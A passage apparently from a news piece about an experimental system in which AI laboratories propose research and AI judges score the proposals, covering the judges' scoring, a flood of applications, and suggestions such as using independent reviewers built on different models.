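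The system was better at checking results than at keeping the search broad. A laboratory that had not taken part in the early work proposed to rebuild the whole experiment, and reported that growth could reach the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Other laboratories tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it. On a 100-point scale, the boldness judge's scores were on average about twelve points lower than those of the other two judges. Asaria and colleagues do not know whether bold proposals were rare or the judge was too harsh.

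When proposals take little effort to write, a call can attract too many. One small call drew nearly a hundred, and Asaria and colleagues are considering limiting the number from each laboratory or charging for applications. Törnberg suggests choosing AI reviewers that run on different models and recording each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others'. Törnberg would also record which model produced each result, so that people can look for shared errors.

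Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with a central planner or an unorganised swarm given the same computing power. They have tried it on capabilities research, where a falling error rate shows whether an idea worked. In alignment research, the skeptics would first have to agree on what counts as a refutation.
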